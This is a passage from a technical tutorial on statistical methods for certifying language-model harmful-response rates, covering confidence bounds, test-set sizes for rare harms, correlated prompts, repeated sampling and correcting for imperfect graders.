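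The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound calculates, for each candidate limit, how improbable the observed average would be if the true average were at that limit. It calculates this probability in two ways and uses the smaller result. The first replaces the squared distance in Hoeffding's formula with relative entropy, a measure of how distinguishable two rates are, which grows much faster than squared distance when the rates are near zero. The second multiplies the binomial probability used by Clopper and Pearson by e, about 2.72. A binomial calculation works for graded scores because, among all scores between 0 and 1 with a given average, those that are always 0 or 1 have the largest variance. After a clean run, the relative-entropy formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, so the bound is again 0.57 percent. For three complete failures in 520 tests, the bound is 1.8 percent, compared with 1.5 percent from the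 exact Clopper–Pearson method.

Whether empirical Bernstein or Hoeffding–Bentkus gives the lower bound depends on the scores. Suppose the 520 responses average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Hoeffding gives a bound of 0.074, empirical Bernstein 0.043 and Hoeffding–Bentkus 0.039. If the responses average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that nearly every response is a little harmful, the bounds are about 0.25, 0.23 and 0.24. Empirical Bernstein gives the lowest bound in the second case because the true variance is far below that of pass/fail results with the same average.

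The third alternative treats the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets, before each response is graded, that the true average is below the limit ε. After a response with score r, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + κ(ε − r)

where κ is the size of the bet and may depend only on earlier scores. Low scores increase the wealth and high ones reduce it. If the true average is at or above ε, the bets are at best fair, and a result called Ville's inequality says that the wealth then has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. So if it does reach 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 5 percent, the developer may certify.

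The upper bound depends heavily on the size of the bets. Kotte caps κ at 0.5 and places no bet on the first response. At a risk limit of 1 percent, each later harmless response multiplies the wealth by 1.005, so 520 harmless responses bring it to 13.3, which is too low to certify that limit. The lowest limit the clean run could certify is 1.16 percent, twice the exact bound. Raising κ to 1/(1 − ε) would recover the exact bound, but then a single complete failure would permanently reduce the wealth to zero. With the cap, such a failure roughly halves it. A developer has to choose the betting rule before seeing the scores, and a rule that suits a run with no failures works poorly for a run with a few.

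### How the bounds did on real model output

Kotte tested these methods on six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Across eight datasets, the models extracted names from text, filled in structured records, and answered trivia, search and multiple-choice exam questions. None of these tasks was a safety test, so the results are evidence about how the bounds behave with language-model output, not about how often any model does harm.

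The procedure, conformal risk control, certifies a checkpoint together with a rule for withholding answers, rather than the checkpoint alone. Each answer comes with a confidence score, and the system withholds answers that score below a threshold. Using 60 percent of the data, the method starts from the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step for as long as the upper bound on the error among released answers stays within the target. Because it stops at the first failure, trying many thresholds doesn't inflate the procedure's error level. The method then uses the other 40 percent to check whether the released answers met the target.

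With δ at 10 percent and error targets from 5 to 20 percent, the study covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 of them, empirical Bernstein 72 and betting 80. None of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the held-out data. Over five random splits of the data, each method had one violation, out of 261 certifications for Hoeffding, 361 for empirical Bernstein and 409 for betting. All three violations were the same combination on the same split.

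The method allows a violation rate of up to 10%, but the observed rates were below 0.5%, which suggests that the bounds were much too cautious for these data. The rates were low partly because the certified cases were mostly easy. Of the 51 certificates from Hoeffding's bound, 47 were in the low-variance group, which made up only 88 of the 716 combinations. Almost any bound will hold when the true error is far below the target, so these counts are weak evidence about checkpoints close to the limit.

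Kotte's simulation of the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, with the true risk set exactly at the limit, is more informative on this point. Of 400,000 samples drawn, at most 7.7 percent led to false certification, within the 10 percent allowed. On the real data, the same bound certified 94 combinations, more than any of the other three bounds, with 6 violations among 479 certificates over the five splits.

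Kotte uses ln(2/δ) in the Hoeffding bound to match the Bernstein formula, although ln(1/δ) is enough for a one-sided bound. This makes the Hoeffding bound looser than necessary and puts it at a disadvantage in the ranking against the betting method, which has no such slack. The ranking also changes when the target is lax. At a target of 30 percent error, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 combinations and empirical Bernstein certified 35, because Bernstein's last term adds more to the bound than its variance term removes. Few developers would set a limit on harmful responses anywhere near that high.

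With only a tenth of each dataset available for calibration, the betting bound certified 4.2 percent of combinations, compared with 1.9 percent for empirical Bernstein and 1.1 percent for Hoeffding. Kotte concludes that a practitioner who wants the most certificates needs both Hoeffding and betting, since each certified some cases that the other missed. But a developer who runs two bounds at level δ and accepts a pass from either can have an error level of up to 2δ. To keep the error level within δ, the developer has to choose one bound before the run or run each at δ/2.

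### When no bound can help

The study's more useful result for a developer may be about when certification is impossible. Suppose a model's error rate over all inputs is μ, above the target α, and the system releases a share s of the answers. The released answers may contribute errors at a rate of at most α, and at the very worst every withheld answer was wrong. So μ can be at most αs + (1 − s), and rearranging gives the smallest share the system must withhold:

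(μ − α) / (1 − α)

A model whose error rate exceeds the target must withhold some of its answers, whatever the bound, confidence score or sample size. The largest model had a 24 percent error rate when extracting names from news articles, so it would have to withhold at least 15.6 percent of its answers to meet a 10 percent target. The smallest model had an 84 percent error rate on questions from Google searches and would have to withhold at least 82 percent of its answers to meet the same target. Kotte found no certificates on that dataset, even at a 20 percent target.

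The same arithmetic applies to harmful responses. A checkpoint that gives them on 3 percent of red-team prompts should not pass at a limit of 1 percent. To meet that limit, an added filter would have to block at least 2 percent of all responses, assuming it blocked only harmful ones. A filter whose scores were unrelated to harm would have to block every response.

A developer should roughly estimate the failure rate on a separate set of prompts before working out which bound is tightest. If the estimate is already above the allowed rate ε, the checkpoint needs more training or a filter.

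### Bounding the average of the worst outcomes

An average score can be low even when a few responses are terrible. If 510 of the 520 responses score 0 and the other ten score 1, the average is 0.019. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. For the worst tenth, which is 52 responses here, it is 10/52, or 0.19.

Averaging the worst tenth of responses adds nothing when results are pass/fail. As long as fewer than a tenth of responses fail, that average is ten times the failure rate, so a bound on one gives a bound on the other. The average is useful when scores distinguish bad responses from much worse ones.

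Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, compare three ways to bound tail risk, such as the average score of the worst tenth of responses. The first two put an upper limit on the whole distribution of scores. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the observed share of scores below any given value can be from the true share, using the same margin for all values. For 520 responses and δ = 5 percent, the margin is 6 percentage points, so the calculation must allow for 6 percent of responses having the worst possible score, 1. Even if all 520 scored 0, the bound on the average of the worst tenth would be 0.60. The Berk–Jones method narrows the margin at the extremes, where the observed share varies less. Both methods are valid for any number of prompts.

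The third bound estimates the average of the worst outcomes directly and adds a multiple of the estimate's standard error. It is tighter because it doesn't also cover every other feature of the distribution. However, the theorem behind it holds only in the limit of many prompts, while the paper's introduction promises guarantees for finite samples. The theorem also assumes that scores are continuously distributed. If all 520 responses score 0, the estimated standard error and the bound are both zero, so the bound fails in the same way as the textbook interval.

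To test the three methods, Chen and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, to generate 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts known to draw out toxic text. A toxicity classifier that takes little compute screened the responses, and each method determined how strict the screen had to be for the remaining responses to meet a target under a second, more trusted score. All three met their targets on held-out prompts. The third came closest to the target without exceeding it, so it rejected fewer responses and needed less resampling.

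The experiment used an existing classifier, Detoxify, in place of human raters to produce the trusted score. The cheap screen was a version of Detoxify retrained on a skewed sample. The rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.78, and the method needed less resampling when the correlation was higher. The experiment shows that the third bound can work with thousands of prompts and a good spread of scores. A run on 520 red-team prompts with almost no failures has neither, so a developer with such a run should use one of the first two bounds, or define what counts as a failure and count the failures.

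### Choosing a bound

For pass/fail results like those in the running example, Clopper–Pearson is the natural choice. For graded scores, Hoeffding–Bentkus is a good default, and empirical Bernstein is worth considering if earlier tests suggest the scores will be close together.

Computing time matters little when choosing between bounds. Bowyer and colleagues describe the computing time of every method they compared as negligible next to that of running the evaluation. In Kotte's study, the statistical work took less than an hour on one ordinary processor, while generating single answers took 45 to 90 minutes per model on a data-centre GPU, and drawing ten samples for each input took three to five times longer. Berk–Jones is the slowest of the methods here, and Chen and colleagues repeated it only 3 times, compared with 15 times for the others. Most of the expense comes from running the model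 and grading its responses, especially if people do the grading.

The table gives each bound at δ = 5 percent for two results on 520 prompts. Every row assumes independent prompts and correct grading.

| Bound | Further assumptions | 0 failures | 3 failures | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | Pass/fail results | 0.57% | 1.48% | One line of code |
| Wilson, one-sided | Pass/fail results; approximate | 0.52% | 1.43% | Short formula |
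| Textbook normal | Pass/fail results with many failures and many passes | 0% (invalid) | 1.12% (too low) | Short formula |
| Hoeffding | Scores in a fixed range | 5.37% | 5.94% | Short formula |
| Empirical Bernstein | Scores in a fixed range | 1.66% | 3.14% | Short formula |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | Scores in a fixed range | 0.57% | 1.76% | Brief numerical search |
| Betting, κ capped at 0.5 | Scores in a fixed range; betting rule fixed beforehand | 1.16% | Depends on the order of responses | One pass through the scores per candidate limit |
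| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz, for the average of the worst tenth | Scores in a fixed range | 60% | 65% | Sorting the scores |

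## How many prompts are needed, and which harms are too rare to certify?

A developer can use the formula for a clean run in reverse, to work out the size of a test before running it. The probability of a clean run at the risk limit, (1 − ε)ⁿ, must be at most δ, which gives

n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε), rounded up

At δ = 5 percent, n is close to 3/ε, so cutting the limit to a tenth takes ten times as many prompts.

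| Risk limit ε | Clean prompts needed, δ = 5% | Clean prompts needed, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

The 520 prompts in the running example are enough for a limit of 1 percent at either error level. A limit of 0.1 percent would take almost six times as many.

Each kind of harm that has its own limit also needs its own prompts. If 40 of the 520 prompts concern weapons, a run with no failures bounds the failure rate on weapons requests at 7.2 percent, compared with 0.57 percent over all 520. If AILuminate's 12,000 or so official prompts were spread evenly over its twelve hazard categories, a run with no failures would bound the rate in each category at 0.3 percent.

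### Good checkpoints that fail the test

A test of 299 prompts that allows no failures is valid for a 1 percent limit, but many good checkpoints will fail it. A checkpoint with a true failure rate of 0.2 percent, one-fifth of the limit, passes only 55 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, a checkpoint needs a failure rate of about 0.017 percent, almost sixty times lower than the limit.

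Adding prompts makes this worse if the developer still allows no failures. With 520 prompts, the same checkpoint with a 0.2 percent failure rate would pass 35 percent of the time. The extra prompts help good checkpoints only if the developer allows as many failures as the Clopper–Pearson bound permits.

| Prompts | Failures allowed | Passes at a true rate of 1% | Passes at 0.5% | Passes at 0.2% |
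|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 520 | 1 | 3% | 27% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3% | 44% | 95% |
| 3,140 | 22 | 5% | 95% | Over 99% |

The number of prompts needed depends on how often the developer expects the checkpoint to fail. If it fails about once in 500 prompts, 1,000 prompts are more than enough (913 would do, and both sizes allow four failures). If its failure rate is half the limit, 1,000 prompts give it a slightly less than even chance of being certified, and it takes about 3,100 to make certification likely. The developer can get a rough estimate of the failure rate from a small trial on separate prompts.

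The developer has to fix both the number of prompts and the number of allowed failures before the run. Suppose the developer runs 299 prompts, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473, the size at which one failure is allowed. Either test alone would pass a checkpoint with a 1 percent failure rate about 5 percent of the time, but this combination would pass it 7.6 percent of the time.

### How much a clean run changes the odds

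Kaur approaches rare harms differently, by asking how far a clean run should shift someone's belief that a model is unsafe. The calculation compares two possible failure rates, an elevated rate p and an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is the probability of that result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable one:

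Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

After the test, the odds that the rate is elevated equal the prior odds times Λ. If Λ is near 1, the test has barely changed the odds.

A model that fails on 1 percent of prompts has a 0.54 percent chance of a clean run on 520 prompts, compared with 7.4 percent for a model that fails on 0.5 percent. A clean run therefore cuts the odds that a model has the higher rate rather than the lower one by a factor of almost 14. For rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the chances of a clean run are 59 and 77 percent, so a clean run cuts the odds by less than a quarter.

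Halving the odds takes 138 prompts when the elevated rate is 1 percent, 1,386 when it is 0.1 percent and 13,862 when it is 0.01 percent. Reducing the odds to a hundredth of their starting value takes 915, 9,204 and 92,097 prompts at the same three rates.

How large a change to demand depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the prior odds that the model is unsafe are O, then Kaur's rule requires a likelihood ratio of at most 1/(L × O). Someone who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad needs a ratio of 0.01. A developer who also considers it a hundred times as bad, but starts from odds of 100 to 1 that the model is safe, needs a ratio of only 1 and so needs no test. The rule is coherent, but outsiders may not accept the developer's prior.

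Given a largest affordable number of prompts N and a required ratio τ, the lowest elevated rate against which a clean run can supply that much evidence is about

−ln(τ) / (N × (1 − r))

Kaur sets N at 100,000 and both r and τ at one half, which puts the boundary at 0.0014 percent, or about one response in 72,000. Below that rate, even a clean run on 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds. For such harms, Kaur advises relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. One example is red-teaming procedures that succeed often against unsafe models and rarely against safe ones.

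The boundary depends on the required change in the odds and the rates being compared. Requiring a tenfold change in the odds raises it to 0.0046 percent. Comparing the elevated rate with zero, instead of with half of itself, lowers it to 0.0007 percent. A clean run is still useful just below the boundary, because it shifts the odds by almost the required amount.

The failure rates in Kaur's examples are also assumptions. Kaur calls them defensible rather than authoritative, and doesn't claim that any category of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm falls below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of those rates. A developer can still plan a certification test without knowing the true rate, because the plan requires knowing which rate would be unacceptable, and that is a decision about the risk limit.

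A harm is therefore too rare to certify when its acceptable rate is too low to test. Suppose users send ten million requests of some dangerous kind each year, and the developer wants to expect at most ten harmful responses. The limit is then one harmful response per million requests, and even a model that never fails would have to pass about three million test prompts without a failure to be certified.

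Kaur suggests that a stricter grader can make it feasible to test for a rare harm, because counting borderline responses as failures raises the failure rate. This helps more with finding problems than with ruling out the worst ones. If 520 responses contain nothing even borderline, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57 percent, both for borderline and severe failures together and for severe failures alone. A smaller upper bound for severe failures would require some further reason to think that they make up only a small share of the total.

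Finding a failure can be much more informative than finding none. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 0.01 percent, a single harmful response nearly doubles the odds that the rate is elevated, while a clean run lowers them by less than 3 percent. Kaur calculates that a clean run becomes the stronger evidence when the elevated rate is above about 0.13 percent, and that at 1 percent it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. At 1 percent, though, both results favour the lower rate, because a model failing that often would produce about five failures in 520 prompts. If testers can reproduce a harmful response, they have also shown that the model is capable of giving it, regardless of how many clean responses they collect.

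### Eight test suites and two different tasks

Kaur also compares eight widely used test suites against these requirements. The suites differ in this calculation only in their number of prompts, so the results describe their size and not their quality.

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to certify a limit of 1 percent at δ = 5 percent, all but XSTest, which has 250 prompts. None is large enough for 0.1 percent. A model with a 0.1 percent failure rate would have a 73 percent chance of passing all 313 StrongREJECT prompts and a 12 percent chance of passing all 2,100 questions in the SafetyBench subset, the largest suite. XSTest and SafetyBench don't measure the rate of harmful responses, so they could not bound it even with more prompts.

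The suites are much worse at detecting a difference between two models. If one model fails 1 percent of the time and another 0.5 percent, the chance of finding a statistically significant difference ranges from 15 percent with XSTest to 59 percent with SafetyBench. With HarmBench's 400 prompts, it is 19 percent. Raising the chance to 80 percent would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. When the higher failure rate is 8 percent, half of the suites are adequate.

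The figures of 3,679 prompts for a comparison and 299 for a certificate exaggerate the difference between the tasks. The comparison test has an 80 percent chance of success, but a model with a failure rate of 0.5 percent would pass the 299-prompt test only 22 percent of the time. To have about an 80 percent chance of certifying that model at a limit of 1 percent, a developer would need roughly 1,950 prompts and would allow up to 12 failures. A comparison still needs nearly twice as many responses from each model, because both models' rates have sampling error, while a fixed risk limit has none.

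Kaur's power calculation treats the two models' results as independent samples. Developers usually run both models on the same prompts, and if the models tend to fail on the same ones, a prompt-by-prompt comparison requires fewer prompts. This doesn't reduce the number needed for certification, which involves only one model.

### The precedent in software reliability

Engineers working on aircraft and nuclear plants ran into the same limit decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Testers running one copy would expect to wait over a million years for a failure, and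 with 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could test for a shorter time, fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from six programs. Even if the trend continued throughout, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

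They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Language models are much closer to this exception than flight software is, because a developer can run thousands of prompts at once. The flight requirement is also far stricter. At ten inputs a second, it allows about three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs, while Kaur's boundary is about 14 in a million prompts. The precedent supports Kaur's reasoning, but it isn't a basis for choosing any particular number for language models.

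Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no prior belief about the failure rate, a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. Similarly, starting from a uniform prior, 520 prompts without a failure give about an even chance that the next 520 similar prompts will also produce none. A developer who expects to serve millions of such requests has therefore learned little about whether any of them will fail.

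A stronger claim has to rest on prior belief, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that developers could justify enough of it. They considered an organisation whose development method has succeeded on all n previous products. If nothing else is known about the method, the probability that it succeeds on the next product is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten good releases there is still a one in twelve chance that the eleventh is bad. This calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is questionable for a model trained in a new way.

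Developers can combine safeguards to reach very low failure rates, but multiplying the safeguards' individual rates is valid only if they fail independently. If a model gives a harmful response to 1 percent of prompts and a filter misses 1 percent of harmful responses, the product is 0.01 percent. Butler and Finelli explain why this calculation fails for software that uses several separately written versions of a program. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Similarly, a prompt that disguises its purpose well enough to get past the model may well produce a response that also gets past the filter. To certify the combination at 0.01 percent without assuming independence, the developer has to test the model and filter together, which again takes 29,956 prompts with no failures.

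Engineers in some industries responded by not relying on such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further risk reduction. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

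In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and denied having set any fixed limit on what testing can support, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Faster computers had already made much longer tests possible, but other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the test equipment and the program judging the results were correct.

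Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 prompts is a choice of budget. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) gives illustrative figures that put the cost of generating and grading 11,250 responses at about 95 cents. At that price, 100,000 responses would cost less than ten dollars. A frontier model and a careful grader might cost several hundred times as much, which would be a few thousand dollars. The main obstacle is that Kaur's formula assumes independent trials, and nobody has an easy way to write 100,000 prompts that are truly different from one another.

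### Prompts from the same template

People often build test sets by writing a few templates and varying them. If a checkpoint refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next version too, so the second prompt adds less information than an unrelated one would.

Survey statisticians measure this likeness with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results within a family are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 if all the prompts in a family always pass or fail together. For example, if the overall failure rate is 1 percent and ρ is 0.1, a prompt has a 10.9 percent chance of failing once another prompt from its family has failed.

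When families contain m prompts each, the variance of the observed failure rate is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. If the 520 prompts in the running example came in 52 families of 10, with ρ = 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the effective sample size about 274. With families of 25 and the same ρ, the effective sample size would be about 153.

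Kaur warns against replacing 520 with the effective sample size of 274 in the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials and the effective sample size is only a way of matching the variance. Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary bound on the actual counts together with one from a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial.

The beta-binomial model gives each family its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p. The larger ρ is, the more these rates differ. After j clean responses from a family, the probability that the next one fails is

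p(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + jρ)

With ρ = 0.1, if the first nine prompts in a family were clean, the tenth is half as likely to fail as the first was, so a pass on it is much weaker evidence. The probability of a clean run is the product of each prompt's chance of passing, and the upper bound is the value of p at which this probability equals δ.

For a clean run on 52 families of 10, at δ = 5 percent, the two calculations give:

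| ρ | Effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound | Clopper–Pearson bound using the effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 274 | 0.82% | 1.09% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1.96% | 3.12% |
| 1 | 52 | 5.60% | 5.60% |

At ρ = 0.1, the checkpoint passes a 1 percent limit with the beta-binomial bound but fails it with the shortcut. The shortcut is too strict here, which is a safer error than being too lenient.

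A clean run gives no information about ρ, because estimating how strongly failures cluster requires some failures. The developer can assume a deliberately high value or take ρ from an earlier checkpoint that failed more often on the same prompts, though the new checkpoint may fail in a different pattern. The most cautious option is to count families instead of prompts, which raises the bound in the example from 0.57 to 5.6 percent.

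Even counting families may be difficult. A language model wrote most of AdvBench's requests, so there is no list of templates, and someone has to decide which requests are versions of the same request. A developer writing a new test set can avoid much of this by using many templates with one or two prompts each. With 299 unrelated templates and one prompt from each, a clean run would certify a limit of 1 percent without any estimate of ρ.

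### Another prompt or another response?

Several responses to the same prompt also form a family, often a closely related one. Anthropic's 2023 test of Claude 2 collected five responses to each of 328 prompts, which helped to find prompts on which the model sometimes fails. Kaur notes that, according to the model card, the model failed in about half of its responses to one of the four prompts counted as failures. A single response would have missed that problem about half the time, while five would have missed it only about 3 percent of the time.

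The five responses to each prompt would have been much less useful for certification. Suppose all 1,640 responses, from 328 prompts, had been harmless. The upper bound on the rate of harmful responses would be 0.18 percent if the five responses to a prompt were independent of each other, and 0.91 percent if they always agreed. One response to each of 1,640 unrelated prompts would give a bound of 0.18 percent without any assumption about how much repeated responses agree.

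Repeats make more sense when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs a and each response costs b, including grading, then the number of responses per prompt that gives the most precise failure rate for a fixed budget is about

√( (a / b) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

Suppose a prompt costs 5 dollars in expert time and a response costs 5 cents. The best number of responses per prompt is then 10 if ρ is 0.5, and 3 if ρ is 0.9. It falls to 1 if a program generates the prompts at almost no cost.

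Broadwater's method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, relies much more on repetition. It is based on a practice in electronics, where engineers run parts under heat or vibration to make weaknesses appear sooner. Broadwater took 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, and sent each 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports about 225 prompts for an otherwise very similar design.

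The four models were GPT-4o and three open-weight models. At temperature 0, with three responses per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 responses per prompt, the failure rates were 7.8 percent for GPT-OSS and 19.5 percent for Gemma. Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times can hide large differences in reliability.

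The number of responses can't explain most of this gap. Using three responses per prompt instead of 100 makes the estimated average noisier, but it doesn't systematically improve the score. Converted to the first test's scale, the second test's labels give scores of 0.924 for GPT-OSS and 0.876 for Gemma. With 270 responses, chance should move a score by only about 0.02, so something else probably differed between the two tests, perhaps the grading.

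How much the models differ also depends on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text, and most of Gemma's were responses that didn't explicitly refuse. If only harmful responses are counted, the failure rates were 1.3 percent for GPT-OSS and 5.4 percent for Gemma.

When Broadwater sampled more responses per prompt, fewer prompts were free of failures in every model. If a model fails on a prompt 2 percent of the time, the chance that all its responses are clean is 94 percent for three responses but only 13 percent for 100. If users or attackers can repeat a request many times, even a low failure rate per response gives them a good chance of eventually getting a harmful one.

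Broadwater used the most repeats at temperature 0, expecting failures to be rarer there. In an initial trial with Gemma, the failure rate rose with temperature, from 5.5 percent at 0 to 7.6 percent at 1.0. But in the main test, the failure rates of three of the models changed little as temperature rose, and GPT-OSS's fell from about 8 to 3 percent. Responses to the same prompt also vary least at temperature 0, so the extra repeats probably added less than they would have at a higher temperature.

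Broadwater treats each response as an independent trial but acknowledges that correlated responses would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. For a claim about new prompts, the effect could be very large. If a checkpoint gave 9,000 clean responses to 90 prompts, the upper bound would be 0.03 percent if we counted every response as independent, but 3.3 percent if we counted only the prompts. One clean response to each of the 520 prompts in the running example would give a bound of 0.57 percent from about a seventeenth as many responses, provided the prompts were unrelated.

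## What if the grader marks responses wrongly?

If a grading program flags none of the 520 responses in the running example, the upper bound of 0.57 percent applies to how often the program flags a response. The actual failure rate may be higher because the program may miss some failures, and a program that never flagged anything would give every checkpoint a clean run.

We can describe a grader's mistakes with two numbers. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless responses it flags. To measure either, we need to know which responses are real failures, and in practice we rely on careful people to judge that. The same definitions apply when the grader is a static analyser, a program that looks for flaws in code without running it.

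### Correcting the flag rate

A flagged response is either a real failure that the grader caught or a harmless response that it flagged by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the flag rate q is therefore

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. The correction works only if the grader is more likely to flag a real failure than a harmless response.

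Suppose the grader in the running example has no false alarms and a known sensitivity of 80 percent. Then q is 0.8p, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57/0.8, or 0.72 percent. The checkpoint still passes at a risk limit of 1 percent, as it would with any known sensitivity of at least 58 percent.

Assuming no false alarms is the cautious choice, because for a given flag rate, a higher false-alarm rate f means a lower true failure rate p. Ignoring false alarms therefore only makes the checkpoint harder to certify. Missed failures are the dangerous mistake because they make the checkpoint look safer than it is, and a run with no flags doesn't reveal them.

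### When the sensitivity is an estimate

The developer has to estimate the grader's sensitivity by collecting responses that people have judged to be failures and counting how many the grader flags. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives a lower confidence bound on the sensitivity, just as it gives an upper bound on the flag rate.

Each of these two bounds can be wrong, so the developer divides δ between them. If each gets 2.5 percent, the upper bound on the flag rate after 520 unflagged responses is 0.71 percent. Dividing this by the lower bound on the sensitivity gives an upper bound on the failure rate that is wrong at most 5 percent of the time. The table shows the result for a grader that catches 80 percent of the labelled failures.

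| Real failures labelled | Caught by the grader | Lower bound on sensitivity | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44% | 1.59% |
| 20 | 16 | 56% | 1.25% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% | 1.07% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% | 0.998% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% | 0.96% |

Passing at 1 percent requires about 100 labelled failures, which are hard to find if the checkpoint rarely fails. If it fails on 1 percent of prompts, people would have to read about 10,000 responses to find that many. A random sample of 300 would contain about three failures. Even if the grader caught all three, the lower bound on its sensitivity would be only 29 percent, and the upper bound on the checkpoint's failure rate would be 2.4 percent. If people instead read all 520 test responses and found no failures, the upper bound would return to 0.57 percent.

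More prompts can make up for a poorly known grader sensitivity as long as the grader flags nothing. More prompts help much less when the grader raises false alarms and the developer wants to subtract them. Feng and colleagues derive a pass mark for the flag rate that allows for random error in the flag rate itself, the estimated sensitivity and the estimated false-alarm rate.

Suppose people have labelled 50 failures from earlier models and 300 harmless responses, and the grader flagged 80 percent of the failures and 2 percent of the harmless responses. With 10,000 machine-graded prompts, a risk limit of 1 percent and δ at 5 percent, the pass mark is a flag rate of 1.43 percent or lower. Even a checkpoint that never failed would usually not pass, because false alarms alone would give it a flag rate of about 2 percent. A million prompts would raise the pass mark only to 1.46 percent, because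 about 95 percent of the variance comes from the 300 harmless labels. People would need to label nearly 1,000 harmless responses to give that checkpoint a 50 percent chance of passing.

If the 300 harmless responses were a random sample of the checkpoint's own output, they would be enough to certify it at 1 percent without any grader.

Human time is better spent reading the flagged responses. At a flag rate of 2 percent, 10,000 prompts produce about 200 flags. If people read all of these and found no real failures, the false alarms would no longer affect the calculation. The 50 labelled failures give a lower bound of 66 percent on the grader's sensitivity, so the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.06 percent. This assumes that the reviewers don't dismiss real failures and that the 50 old failures resemble the ones this checkpoint would produce.

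Feng and colleagues also work out when their method is more likely than human labels alone to certify a good checkpoint. If the failure-rate limit is 1 percent and the true rate is 0.5 percent, the grader needs a sensitivity above about 80 percent, even with no false alarms. At 95 percent sensitivity, it needs a false-alarm rate below about 0.35 percent. Their synthetic example uses a limit of 25 percent, where graders are much more useful.

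Feng and colleagues say their control of false certification holds for finite samples, but the theorem behind it includes an error term that vanishes only as the samples grow. The method uses a normal approximation, which they acknowledge may be imprecise for rare failures. If the grader catches three failures out of three, the formula's variance term for sensitivity is zero, so it treats three examples as proof that the grader catches every failure. They suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for such cases, and the table above uses them.

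### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine grades with a few human ones without estimating s or f. People label a random sample of the responses, and the developer corrects the grader's flag rate by the average difference between human and machine marks. Suppose the grader flags 12 percent of 10,000 responses. On 300 other responses that people also labelled, the grader flags 36 and people find 24 failures. The grader's rate on those 300 is 4 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 8 percent.

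The general formula includes a weight λ, which determines how much the machine grades count:

estimate = λ × machine flag rate + average of (human mark − λ × machine mark)

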